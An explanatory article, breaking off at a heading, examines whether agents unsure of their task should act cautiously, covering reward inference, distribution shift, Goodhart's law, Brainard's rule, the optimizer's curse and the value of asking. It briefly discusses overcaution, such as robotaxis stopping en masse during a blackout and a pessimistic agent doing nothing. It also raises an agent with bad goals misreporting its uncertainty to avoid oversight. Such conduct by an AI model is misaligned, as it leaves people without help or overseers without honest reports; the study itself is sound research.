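# Should an agent act more cautiously when it only partly knows its task?

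## An agent that knows only part of its task

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. People convey the task through instructions, examples, training or a score, but these seldom cover every case the agent will meet. Task uncertainty is the remaining doubt about what the agent should achieve. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think an agent should respond to this uncertainty conservatively, by asking questions, waiting, preferring reversible steps, or settling for a modest but reliable result.

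An agent that is unsure of its task can still have good reason to press ahead, so it is unclear whether uncertainty alone justifies more caution. Most people would nonetheless advise a new employee in that position to be more cautious.

### From evidence to candidate reward functions

Researchers usually write a task as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. For example, a robot might gain points for delivering a parcel and lose points for crushing a flowerbed. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, and the best policy for a given reward function is the one with the highest expected total score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses "world model" to mean everything in the problem except the rewards, which leaves the situations, the available actions and their consequences. Two people can agree on the world model and still want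 different things from the robot.

The agent never observes the intended reward function, only evidence about it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of human behaviour around a robot as such evidence. Their idea is that a person's behaviour amounts to a choice among options, and that people tend to choose what scores well under the reward function they have in mind. Someone who demonstrates a path has chosen it over all the other paths they could have shown. Someone who hits the off switch could have left it alone, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stand still from that moment on. Bayes' rule turns the choice into probabilities:

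P(r | choice) ∝ P(choice | r) × P(r)

Here P(r) is the probability the agent gave to the candidate reward function r before seeing the choice, and P(choice | r) is the probability that a person who wanted r would make that choice. Jeon and colleagues make the second probability grow exponentially with the chosen option's score under r, at a rate that reflects how reliably the person picks the best option. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the agent has a posterior, which is the probability of each candidate reward function given the evidence.

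Evidence narrows the agent's posterior more for some parts of the task than for others. In one of their illustrations, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns something about rugs and nothing about the goal. A full demonstration is more informative, because some of the paths the person could have taken instead would have missed the goal. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in other kinds of feedback. Demonstrations constrain the reward function only along the route the expert took, and an emergency stop shows that behaviour was unacceptable but not what would have been better. The method combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops by multiplying their likelihoods, so one kind of feedback can supply information that another lacks,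 but the agent stays uncertain about anything that none of the feedback covers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent may know only part of its task even when a designer writes its reward function by hand. The written function is only an observation about what the designer wanted, and the designer wrote it with particular surroundings in mind. Their fictional engineer, Alice, builds a robot for lawns and dirt paths and never thinks about lava. On lava-free ground, a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot should therefore treat the two functions as equally likely, even though Alice specified only one of them.

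### The coffee robot and the vase

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a household example. A robot learns to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients. Later it encounters a counter with a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is equally consistent with all three.

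Training runs on clear counters give the robot no evidence about which of the three possibilities is true. Suppose it starts with a probability of one third on each. Every such run is equally likely under "good", "bad" and "neutral", so Bayes' rule multiplies all three probabilities by the same number. After rescaling, each is still one third, no matter how many runs the robot sees.

Plaut treats the vase as a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it works. A situation unlike anything in training is called out of distribution. Plaut accepts that training on more situations helps, and that including vases would solve this particular case. But nobody can train an agent on everything it might find on a counter, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may face situations that were not possible when its training ended.

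AI systems often extend their training to new cases, but even a cleverer robot couldn't work out what its owner wants if its training lacks the necessary information. Two robots could have identical training even though one has an owner who treasures the vase and the other has an owner who would be glad to see it go. Constant supervision would supply the missing information, but it would need one attentive person per robot, and that person might still react too slowly to check each movement before it happens. An AI supervisor could keep up, but it might also misgeneralise.

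Plaut concludes that agents should learn to recognise when they are uncertain or out of distribution, then ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. One person could then supervise many machines. Plaut's projects on this approach cover detecting unfamiliar situations in video games, theorems about agents with a mentor or a safe fallback, and language-model agents that can quit a task.

A robot can look beyond its training data for evidence of what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually been acting in a place before the robot gets there. If a fragile vase is still intact in a room someone has been crossing, that person probably took care not to break it. In a small simulated room, a robot was given an instruction that mentioned only a purple door. When it followed the instruction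 literally, it walked through the vase. When it used their algorithm, it inferred from the unbroken vase that breakage was bad and walked round. If the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, however, its survival was no evidence of care, so the algorithm gave breakage a weight near zero and the robot broke the vase. Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew how its world worked and that someone had already picked out the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases.

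So equal odds on good, bad and neutral are a slightly artificial starting point for a vase. A robot that knows anything about kitchens should lean towards "bad". It would still be guessing, and it would have less basis for a guess about a less familiar object.

Today's language models bring a great deal of such background knowledge to a task, but they may still need to ask the user questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that training cannot remove this kind of uncertainty, because it arises when the user leaves something out of the request. A user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out has not said in which country, and knowing every release date would not settle which country the user means. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries contain such ambiguities. That figure probably overstates how often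 a clarifying question would be worthwhile, since many ambiguous queries have a reading that almost everyone intends.

Plaut acknowledges several limits to the argument. Some failures already occur in training, but developers either miss them because they are rare or decide to accept them. Agents that each behave safely alone can still cause harm when they interact, and most privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. Asking for help also becomes impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor. Plaut responds that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work that they cannot at least partly supervise, though commercial pressure may lead companies to do it anyway. The most serious limit is that an agent with bad goals would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut therefore proposes the approach as part of training and does not expect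 it to catch an agent that has already gone wrong.

### Doubt about the task and doubt about the world

The coffee robot may know that its arm will knock the vase to the floor and that the vase will shatter, but not know whether this matters. This is task uncertainty. If the robot did not know whether the vase was glass or rubber, it would be uncertain about the world.

Real situations often involve uncertainty about both rewards and how the world behaves. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. The tyres may lose their grip, and the road no longer looks like any road the car has learned to judge. The paper's experiments deal only with uncertainty about rewards and leave uncertainty about how the world behaves to further work. Which kind of uncertainty an agent faces also depends on how one describes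 the case. A robot that knows its owner hates crushed seedlings, but can't tell whether the strip ahead is sown, is unsure about the world, and a better camera might settle the matter. If the robot can see that the strip is bare soil but doesn't know whether the owner minds wheel tracks, it needs evidence about the owner rather than a better camera.

A separate question is whether the agent could find out what it doesn't know. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word. Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to ignorance is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the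 difference may be irrelevant if the agent has to decide on the spot. It becomes relevant when the agent can refuse, delay or look for information.

Task uncertainty can usually be reduced, like uncertainty about the Swahili word, because somebody knows what the task is or could decide. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot that must answer in a single message cannot reduce its uncertainty about the film question, but it can if it is allowed to ask the user. Even then, the user may not know the answer or may never have thought about it. The person who could resolve the uncertainty may also be unavailable, such as a delivery robot's owner who is asleep at three in the morning.

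### What caution can look like

A conservative or cautious action gives up some expected reward, speed or scope in order to avoid outcomes that might be bad under one of the candidate reward functions. Several quite different things fit that description:

- asking a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy that can choose an action when the agent asks;
- waiting, in case the answer turns up without a question;
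- stopping, or switching to some other safe fallback that is acceptable under every candidate reward function;
- acting reversibly, for instance by moving the vase to another shelf when the alternative is the bin;
- acting on a smaller scale, such as driving slowly on the snow or tidying one drawer before the whole kitchen;
- taking a smaller reward that is certain over a larger one that is not.

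Plaut prefers to call errors "irreparable" rather than "irreversible", because people can remedy some irreversible errors well enough. For example, a broken mug can be replaced with an inexpensive new one.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a simple test of the last item on the list. An agent sees pictures of handwritten digits and earns 1 point for naming the digit and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action always earns 0.25. The agent then sees pictures of clothing, such as an ankle boot. Most people would take the 0.25. A single neural network that extrapolated from the digits and chose the action with the highest predicted reward took it less than 2% of the time, because it passed over the sure reward if even one of the ten digits had a higher predicted reward.

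The right form of caution depends partly on the source of the doubt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has a language-model shopping agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how much necessary detail the request leaves out. Low confidence because the shop stocks many similar shirts is a reason to proceed carefully. If the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size or colour, careful browsing will not help much, and the agent should ask.

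Stopping is often the safest choice, but it caused problems during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. The delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that such vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. He attributed the problem to operational management, since the cars' software did not appear to have failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake or a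 fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block the emergency services.

The cars were mostly unsure about traffic rather than their task, but the lesson also applies to agents that are unsure about their task. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but many cars became unsure for the same reason at the same time, and there were too few people to answer them. A car that stops in a junction also holds up everyone behind it, so whether stopping is a safe fallback depends on where the agent is.

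### A shortcut over unfamiliar ground

A small example lets us compare these ideas numerically. A delivery robot has a known route, worth 6 under every candidate reward function. It also sees a shortcut over a kind of ground it never encountered in training. The robot knows how long the crossing would take and what its wheels would do to the surface, but not whether anyone cares about the surface. The shortcut is worth 10 if the surface doesn't matter, because the parcel arrives sooner, and -20 if it does. Based on everything it has seen, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the surface not mattering and 0.1 to it mattering.

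| | Ground does not matter (probability 0.9) | Ground matters (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Known route | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 10 | -20 |

The set-up resembles Alice's lava but simplifies it by assuming that the robot's list of candidate reward functions contains the true one and that its probabilities are reasonable given its evidence. Real agents can't count on either. The table also leaves out other things the robot might be able to do, such as sending its owner a photograph of the ground or waiting at the edge until somebody comes by. Should the robot take the shortcut?

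## Why averaging over possible tasks does not by itself make an agent cautious

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. The known route is worth 6 whatever the owner wants, and the shortcut is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

The robot accepts a one-in-ten chance of doing something its owner would hate, in return for an expected gain of 1.

The possible loss affects this choice only through the average. Suppose the shortcut were worth either 8 or 6, at even odds. The mean would still be 7, so the robot would still take it, and the worst result would only equal the known route. The robot would also take the shortcut if it were worth either 1,007 or −993 at even odds, because the mean would again be 7.

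### Averaging first and planning afterwards

The same thing happens with any number of candidate reward functions and with plans of any length. Let r(s) be the score that candidate r gives to situation s, and suppose a policy leads the agent through situations s₁, s₂ and so on. Averaged over the candidates, the policy's expected total is

Σ P(r) × E[r(s₁) + r(s₂) + …] = E[m(s₁) + m(s₂) + …], where m(s) = Σ P(r) × r(s)

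Here Σ sums over the candidates and E averages over the ways the world might turn out. The two sides are equal because both are sums of the same products, taken in a different order. The function m is the mean reward, so an agent unsure which of a thousand reward functions is right ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain of m. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix that an agent that infers a range of possible rewards and then plans for the expected reward ignores the range it inferred. Their own robot planned for the worst case instead.

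The equation assumes that the agent's predictions about the world and its policy are both the same under every candidate reward function. The assumption about policy fails if the agent will learn more about the task later, since it could then act differently depending on which candidate turned out to be right. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent that works for a while before a person reveals the true reward function. They proved that its expected value has two parts, the mean reward it collects while waiting and its ability to do well afterwards on whatever the person reveals. As the expected wait grows without limit, only the first part remains, and the agent can't do better than maximise the mean reward.

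The robot takes the known route, worth 6, only if the shortcut's average value is lower. If p is the probability that the ground matters, that average is 10 − 30p, which falls below 6 once p exceeds about 13%. It would also fall below 6 if p stayed at 10% but the damage were sufficiently worse than −30. Neither change is large, so an agent that only averages may still act cautiously quite often. But its caution depends on its beliefs about the ground and the damage, and an equally uncertain agent with slightly different beliefs would take the shortcut.

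### A blue door and a red window

Averaging can also produce behaviour that looks careful at first. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, imagines an agent trained to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only red object in the maze. Each training run ended when the agent reached the door. The agent then enters a new maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window.

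The agent's training fits at least six reward functions. The reward might be for red doors, for doors of any colour or for red objects of any kind, and in each case it might come once, on arrival, or on every turn the agent spends there. Armstrong considers the every-turn versions less likely. The new maze has no red door, so the agent goes to both the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the layout and on the probabilities. If the run continues after both visits, the agent can gain nothing more from on-arrival rewards, so only the possible every-turn rewards affect what it does next. It stays forever beside whichever object is more likely to give a reward every turn.

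The agent hedges by visiting both objects. None of the six candidate reward functions penalises a visit to the wrong object, so the agent covers more possibilities by doing more. A restrained agent would have done less, perhaps by stopping at the entrance. The agent isn't restrained in the second half of the story either. With a probability of 51% on doors and 49% on red objects, it gives every remaining turn to the door. Armstrong adds that it would give up something to ask which reward function was right if it could.

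This all-or-nothing ending is an example of what people in the field fear from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it hard. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends such behaviour in a simpler setting. A robot stands between a left square and a right square. It assigns 50.1% probability to the hypothesis that each turn on the left earns 1 point, and 49.9% to the hypothesis that each turn on the right does instead. Its best policy is to go left and stay, because walking back and forth would waste turns in the middle, which earn nothing under either hypothesis. Armstrong argues that even a person who wanted the robot on the right should accept this policy before knowing which hypothesis the robot would find more likely, because committing to one side earns more on average than splitting time between the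 two.

That argument only works if the true reward function is as likely to come out ahead as behind. Armstrong gives four conditions under which people needn't unduly fear this kind of over-optimisation:

- The agent maximises the probability-weighted mixture of reward functions rather than the single likeliest one. Suppose a third square earns 0.7 a turn if "left" is right and 0.5 if "right" is. The mixture values it at about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot settles on the compromise. A robot that considered only the likeliest hypothesis would still go left.
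- The true reward function is among the candidates, and the agent doesn't give it an unfairly low probability. A learning method that favours simple explanations may do exactly that, since what people want is rarely simple. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to guarantee.
- The candidates share a common scale. Otherwise the agent puts its effort into whichever candidate offers the biggest numbers for the least work.
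- If the true reward has diminishing returns, the agent's candidates include them.

In the shortcut example, the robot's choice depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the "ground matters" column by ten gives the known route 60 there and the shortcut −200. A perfectly reliable person with that reward function would make the same choices as before. But the known route now has a mean of 11.4 and the shortcut a mean of −11, so the change of units alone has made the robot cautious. Armstrong says that the standard ways of putting reward functions on one scale all introduce small distortions.

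With diminishing returns, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, as long as the robot gives each hypothesis some probability, however small. Armstrong lets the reward for a turn on a square shrink slowly, as 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. If the robot gives the left square 90% and the right 10%, then after about 3,000 turns on the left, another turn there is worth less than a first turn on the right, ignoring the time spent crossing. Armstrong thinks much of the fear of Goodhart's law comes from tacitly knowing that human values also have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

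These conditions keep an agent from neglecting one candidate in favour of another, but an agent can meet all of them and still act boldly. Averaging can even lead it to do active harm under a candidate that is almost as likely as its rival. In another of Armstrong's variations, a square earns 1.5 a turn if "left" is the correct candidate and loses 0.1 a turn if "right" is. Its mean is about 0.70, so the robot prefers it to the plain left square. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who led the vase experiment described earlier, commented on Armstrong's post that the whole analysis assumes the agent can't learn any more about its reward. Armstrong agreed that an agent that can learn, but plans as though it can't, will go wrong.

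### When unfamiliar usually means worse

An agent that chooses actions only by their average value can still be cautious if it expects unfamiliar things to be bad. In an exchange with Shah on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter named Dearnaley argued for this expectation. Natural selection fitted people to life on this planet, and people then spent thousands of years changing the planet to suit themselves. Their surroundings are now far better for them than a random patch of the universe, so a large or random change will almost certainly make things worse. Dearnaley adds that if people could have predicted that some very different state was good, and could have reached it, they would mostly have done so already. An agent should therefore start with a low estimate for anything far outside what it has observed, and the estimate should allow for extremely bad outcomes.

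In the shortcut example, this might mean starting with a 20% chance that the strange ground matters. The shortcut is then worth 4, and the robot keeps to the known route.

Some evidence supports the argument's first premise. Shah replied that he really liked the idea and that it had motivated the work behind his vase experiment. But this kind of evidence is local, as the vase far from anyone's route showed. People have optimised kitchens much more thoroughly than the back of a storage unit.

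Dearnaley's argument is weaker when it moves from random changes to an agent's plans, because an agent doesn't choose its plans at random. A random rearrangement of a kitchen would be a disaster, but a kitchen fitter's rearrangement usually isn't, since the fitter chose it for a reason. How far Dearnaley's pessimism applies to an agent depends on how well the agent's reasons for choosing a plan match what people want, which is the point in doubt.

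The claim that people would already have reached any good state assumes that they had the means. People in 1700 had no smallpox vaccine because they didn't know how to make one, not because they had rejected it. A very capable AI system could reach many states that people never could, and the absence of those states is not evidence that they are bad. A state can also be new to the agent but familiar to people. For example, a gravel path may be new to a delivery robot even though its owner crosses it every morning.

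Dearnaley acknowledges that a system with strong priors of this kind but little experience might immediately ask people to switch it off because it was too dangerous to exist, or might do nothing at all. Dearnaley suggests more training data as the remedy, because relaxing the priors would bring the danger back.

The argument seems right about large changes to places that people have shaped with care, and doubtful elsewhere. Either way, the caution comes from a belief that surprises tend to be harmful. An agent that thought surprises were as likely to be good as bad could be just as uncertain and would have no reason to be cautious.

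### Uncertain effects and a curved loss

In a well-known case from economics, uncertainty does call for a smaller action, even without pessimism. William Brainard described it in 1967 for governments and central banks that don't know how strongly their policies will work. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, derives the rule for a central bank that sets interest rates, but its core needs only one equation.

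Suppose an owner wants a study tidied, though not so thoroughly that nothing can be found afterwards. The owner wants an improvement of t = 10 on some private scale. The robot puts away a items, and each counts for b towards the improvement, so the result is ab. The loss is the squared distance from the target, (t − ab)², which makes one large miss worse than several small ones. The robot doesn't know b. Its expected loss is

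E[(t − ab)²] = (t − aE[b])² + a²Var[b]

where E[b] is the average of b and Var[b] is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. The first term measures how far the robot expects to miss, and the second grows with the size of the action, because any error about b gets multiplied by a. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = tE[b] / (E[b]² + Var[b])

Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.25. If the robot were certain that b was 1, it would put away 10 items. Because it is uncertain, it should put away 10/1.25 = 8. It then expects to fall short by 2, but its expected loss is 20, compared with 25 if it put away all 10.

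This is consistent with the averaging result. The robot is still maximising the mean of its candidate reward functions, but because each one is curved, their mean peaks at 8. If the robot had first averaged the two values of b and planned with that average, it would have chosen 10. So although an agent can ignore the spread of rewards at a given outcome, it has to account for the spread of a quantity that enters a curved reward function.

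Brainard's rule also applies only to some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the robot knows that each item counts for exactly 1, but thinks the owner is equally likely to want an improvement of 5 or 15. The expected loss is then (10 − a)² + 25. The robot's action doesn't affect the 25, so it should put away 10 items, just as if it knew the target was 10. Uncertainty about how much the owner wants is a reason to do less only if overshooting is worse than undershooting, as it would be if the robot were shredding papers instead of filing them.

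Even where the rule applies, the reduction is often modest, and Williams stresses that "uncertainty does not imply inaction". In Williams's model, the best response to a shift in demand is 80% of the full response when the mean effect is twice its standard deviation, as in the tidying example, and 50% when the two are equal.

The formula also assumes that the unknown effect is independent of everything else that moves the outcome. Add a background disturbance u with a mean of zero, so that the result is ab + u, and the best action becomes

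a = (tE[b] − Cov[b, u]) / (E[b]² + Var[b])

The covariance Cov[b, u] is negative if the background tends to push down when the action turns out to be strong. A covariance of −3 would raise the best action in the example from 8 to 10.4, which is more than the robot would do if it were certain. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, Brainard's result depends crucially on the action's strength being independent of the background, and this independence fails when effects persist from one period to the next. In that paper's model, accounting for uncertainty made the best policy more active for most kinds of shock, though only slightly.

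*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) describes a clear case of this reversal. A central bank that doesn't know how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more forcefully to a shock, because reducing inflation now leaves less of it to develop unpredictably later. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters had the usual effect of making the best response weaker.

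A robot removing a damp patch from a ceiling faces a problem with the same structure. The patch measures 10, removing an amount a adds a² to the robot's loss, and whatever is left changes overnight by an unknown factor g. The expected loss is a² + E[g²](10 − a)², so the best action is 10E[g²]/(1 + E[g²]). If g is certainly 1, the robot should remove 5. If g is 0.5 or 1.5 at even odds, E[g²] rises to 1.25 and the robot should remove about 5.6. The uncertain factor here multiplies what the robot leaves undone, whereas in the tidying example it multiplied the robot's action.

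If acting carried no penalty, the robot would remove the whole patch in either case, and uncertainty would make no difference. Söderström's model is similar. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, explains that the result holds only if the central bank cares about output as well as inflation. A bank that cares only about inflation should act as though it knew the persistence exactly. Pinkwart traces even this exception to an assumption about how persistence and inflation shocks vary together, and shows that other assumptions change the best policy again.

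Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, call Brainard's principle wise in general but argue that it biases central banks towards caution, because acting less is justified only if the bank takes the private sector's behaviour as given. Something similar could happen to the tidying robot if its owner notices that it always does four-fifths of the job and starts asking for more.

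### The best-looking plan is probably overrated

The examples so far have used correct averages. Real agents have only estimates, and choosing the plan with the highest estimate introduces another error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Each estimate is the plan's true value plus some error. Even if the errors average zero across all the plans, the chosen plan's estimate is too high on average, because overestimating a plan makes it more likely to be chosen.

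The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three plans are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that plan should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 plans, the disappointment is around twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect is smaller when the plans differ in value, because the best plan is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures but kept that conclusion.

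An agent that searches through millions of plans is badly exposed to this, and unfamiliar plans are where its estimates are worst. The remedy is to begin with a prior, a view of how good such plans usually are, and to treat each estimate as evidence. If values and errors are both normally distributed and the prior mean is zero, the corrected value is

estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

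Suppose the prior variance is 1. A familiar plan has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4.

| | Raw estimate | Error variance | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 3 | 0.25 | 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 |
| Unfamiliar plan | 4 | 4 | 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 |

The unfamiliar plan, which had looked better, now looks much worse. Estimating the mean properly has made the agent more conservative, even though it has no dislike of risk.

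However, this correction also raises estimates that are below the prior mean. Suppose that every option looks bad, with the familiar plan estimated at −3 and the unfamiliar one at −4. The corrected values are −2.4 and −0.8, so the agent should now choose the unfamiliar plan. That choice is not cautious, though it may well be sensible, as when a patient tries an experimental treatment after all the standard ones have failed.

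The result also depends on the prior. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the correction no longer guarantees unbiased estimates if the prior is wrong. One way to get a reasonable prior is to infer it from the whole batch of options, as hierarchical Bayesian methods do. Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did a separate article a year later, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. It should work well for a shop comparing thousands of similar products, but an agent facing a kind of plan it has never tried has no batch of similar options from which to infer a prior.

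The distribution of the errors also matters. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if value and error both follow a bell curve, a very high score most likely reflects a moderate amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is improbable. If extreme errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, an enormous score may be nearly all error, and shrinking it by a fixed proportion would then leave it far too high.

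Dearnaley's comment proposed a blunter correction that ranks plans by their mean minus some number of standard deviations. That number would grow with the size of the search and reach about five for millions of unrelated options. Shah replied that the proposal conflated the optimiser's curse, the value of information and risk aversion.

Shah observed that correcting for the curse makes a difference only if the correction differs between actions, and he had no good ideas for how an agent should work out those differences. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. The result in the table above depends on the two error variances, which somebody has to supply. But a uniform correction can still matter when one option has a known value. Suppose the robot's value of 7 for the shortcut is a rough estimate, and such shortcuts are usually worth about 5. If the estimate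 and the prior are equally reliable, the corrected value is 6, and the shortcut loses its advantage over the known route.

Risk aversion is something a designer adds deliberately. Shah thought it shouldn't be necessary in principle, though people might want it as a safety margin. An agent that has already corrected its estimates with a good prior has no optimiser's curse left to remove, so any further deduction for spread is risk aversion, and it can be very strong. If the shortcut's original probabilities are right, its mean is 7 and its standard deviation is 9. Deducting more than a ninth of a standard deviation makes the robot choose the known route, and deducting five standard deviations would value the shortcut at −38. How much to deduct then depends on how bad the bad cases are, which can't be worked out from the statistics of searching through many plans.

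The value of information is a separate consideration. Dearnaley gave the example of an agent that is fetching coffee and discovers that the shop also sells mocha. It could bring back a mocha to see what happens, or it could ask first. Shah replied that nobody needs to program the agent to ask, because an agent that is uncertain about its reward, and can learn about it, already has a reason to do so.

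## Asking and deferring to learn the task

Suppose the delivery robot can send its owner a photograph of the strange ground and wait for a reply, and that the delay costs 1 point. If the owner doesn't mind wheel tracks, the robot takes the shortcut for 10. If the owner does mind, it takes the known route for 6. Before the reply arrives, this plan is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 8.6

Taking the shortcut at once has an expected reward of only 7, so the robot asks. It is still only maximizing expected reward. It asks because the reply might change its route, and in the one case in ten where the ground matters, the change saves 26 points. The reply therefore raises the robot's expected reward by 2.6, before subtracting the penalty for asking. This increase is the value of information, and the robot should ask whenever the penalty for getting a reliable reply is less than 2.6.

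The robot can now take different routes under different candidate reward functions, so what it should do first depends on their spread as well as their mean.

The owner might misread the photograph. A mistaken "go ahead" costs the robot 26 and a mistaken "stay off" costs it 4. If the reply is wrong with probability e in either case, asking is worth

8.6 − (0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 4)e = 8.6 − 6.2e

This stays above 7 until e reaches about 0.26. If asking carried no penalty, the robot could tolerate an error rate of up to about 0.42.

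Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the general result, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. For possible pieces of evidence E and available actions a,

Σ P(E) × max E[value of a | E] ≥ max E[value of a]

The left side is the expected value of learning first and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Learning can't be worse in expectation, because the agent could ignore the evidence and make the same choice anyway. It is strictly better only if some possible evidence would change the agent's choice.

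Good's theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that gathering it doesn't change the agent's options or goals, that the agent maximises expected value, and that it is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet the last two conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and an agent that suspects it might update badly can have reason to refuse free evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can also have reason to refuse it, since evidence is sometimes misleading. Designers who use this kind of pessimism to make an agent cautious may therefore also discourage it from asking.

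### Uncertainty, information and the worth of an answer

In a forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Cohen argues that people who expect an uncertain agent to be conservative are looking at the wrong quantity. Uncertainty alone leaves the agent maximising the mean reward, so what should make it careful, on this view, is the expectation of learning more. Cohen measures that expectation as

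E[KL(Pₜ₊ₘ ‖ Pₜ)], where KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(r) log(Q(r)/P(r))

Here Pₜ is the agent's current posterior over reward functions, and Pₜ₊ₘ is its posterior m steps later. The formula roughly measures how poorly the agent expects its current beliefs to approximate its later ones.

In the shortcut example, a reliable reply has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. This equals the entropy of the robot's beliefs, the standard measure of its uncertainty, because the reply would remove all of it. If the owner never answers messages, the entropy is still 0.47 bits but the expected gain from asking is zero, and the robot takes the shortcut.

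Cohen adds that the expected gain from following the agent's own policy goes to zero "pretty fast". A commenter objected that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit, not the speed. Cohen replied that the gains, summed over all time, should be finite, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t. A finite total is plausible, since an agent can't expect to learn more than it is missing at the start. However, it doesn't guarantee that rate, because the gains could come in bursts. For example, a robot could learn nothing for years and then come across a new kind of ground.

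Cohen is right that uncertainty is not enough, but expected information gain isn't quite the right quantity either, because an agent can expect to learn a lot that wouldn't change its choice. Each row below changes the shortcut's possible values and keeps the known route's value at 6.

| Shortcut's possible values | Entropy | Value of a reliable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (probability 0.9) or −20 (0.1) | 0.47 bits | 2.6 |
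| 10 (probability 0.9) or 7 (0.1) | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 10 (probability 0.99) or −300 (0.01) | 0.08 bits | 3.06 |

In the second row, the robot is exactly as uncertain as in the first and would learn just as much from the owner's reply, but it would take the shortcut whatever the owner said. In the third row, it is nearly sure that the ground doesn't matter, yet a reply is worth more than in either of the other rows.

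The value of information can also make an agent bolder. Suppose the ground matters with probability 0.2, so the shortcut is worth 4 on average and a robot with one parcel takes the known route, which is worth 6. Suppose instead that the robot has two parcels, and the owner can't be reached in advance but will complain about any unwelcome tracks. Taking the known route twice earns 12. Trying the shortcut first earns 4 on average, and the robot then knows which route to use for the second parcel, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. That makes 13.2 in total, so the robot tries the shortcut. The desire to learn favours caution when the agent can learn easily by asking or pausing, but it favours experiments when people are hard to reach. If an experiment could do permanent damage, waiting is also valuable because it keeps the other options open.

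One reply can also guide many deliveries. In the original example, a reliable reply is worth 2.6 per parcel, so by the fourth parcel its total value exceeds a penalty of 10 for asking. Once the robot knows the answer, it has no reason to ask again.

### Assistance games

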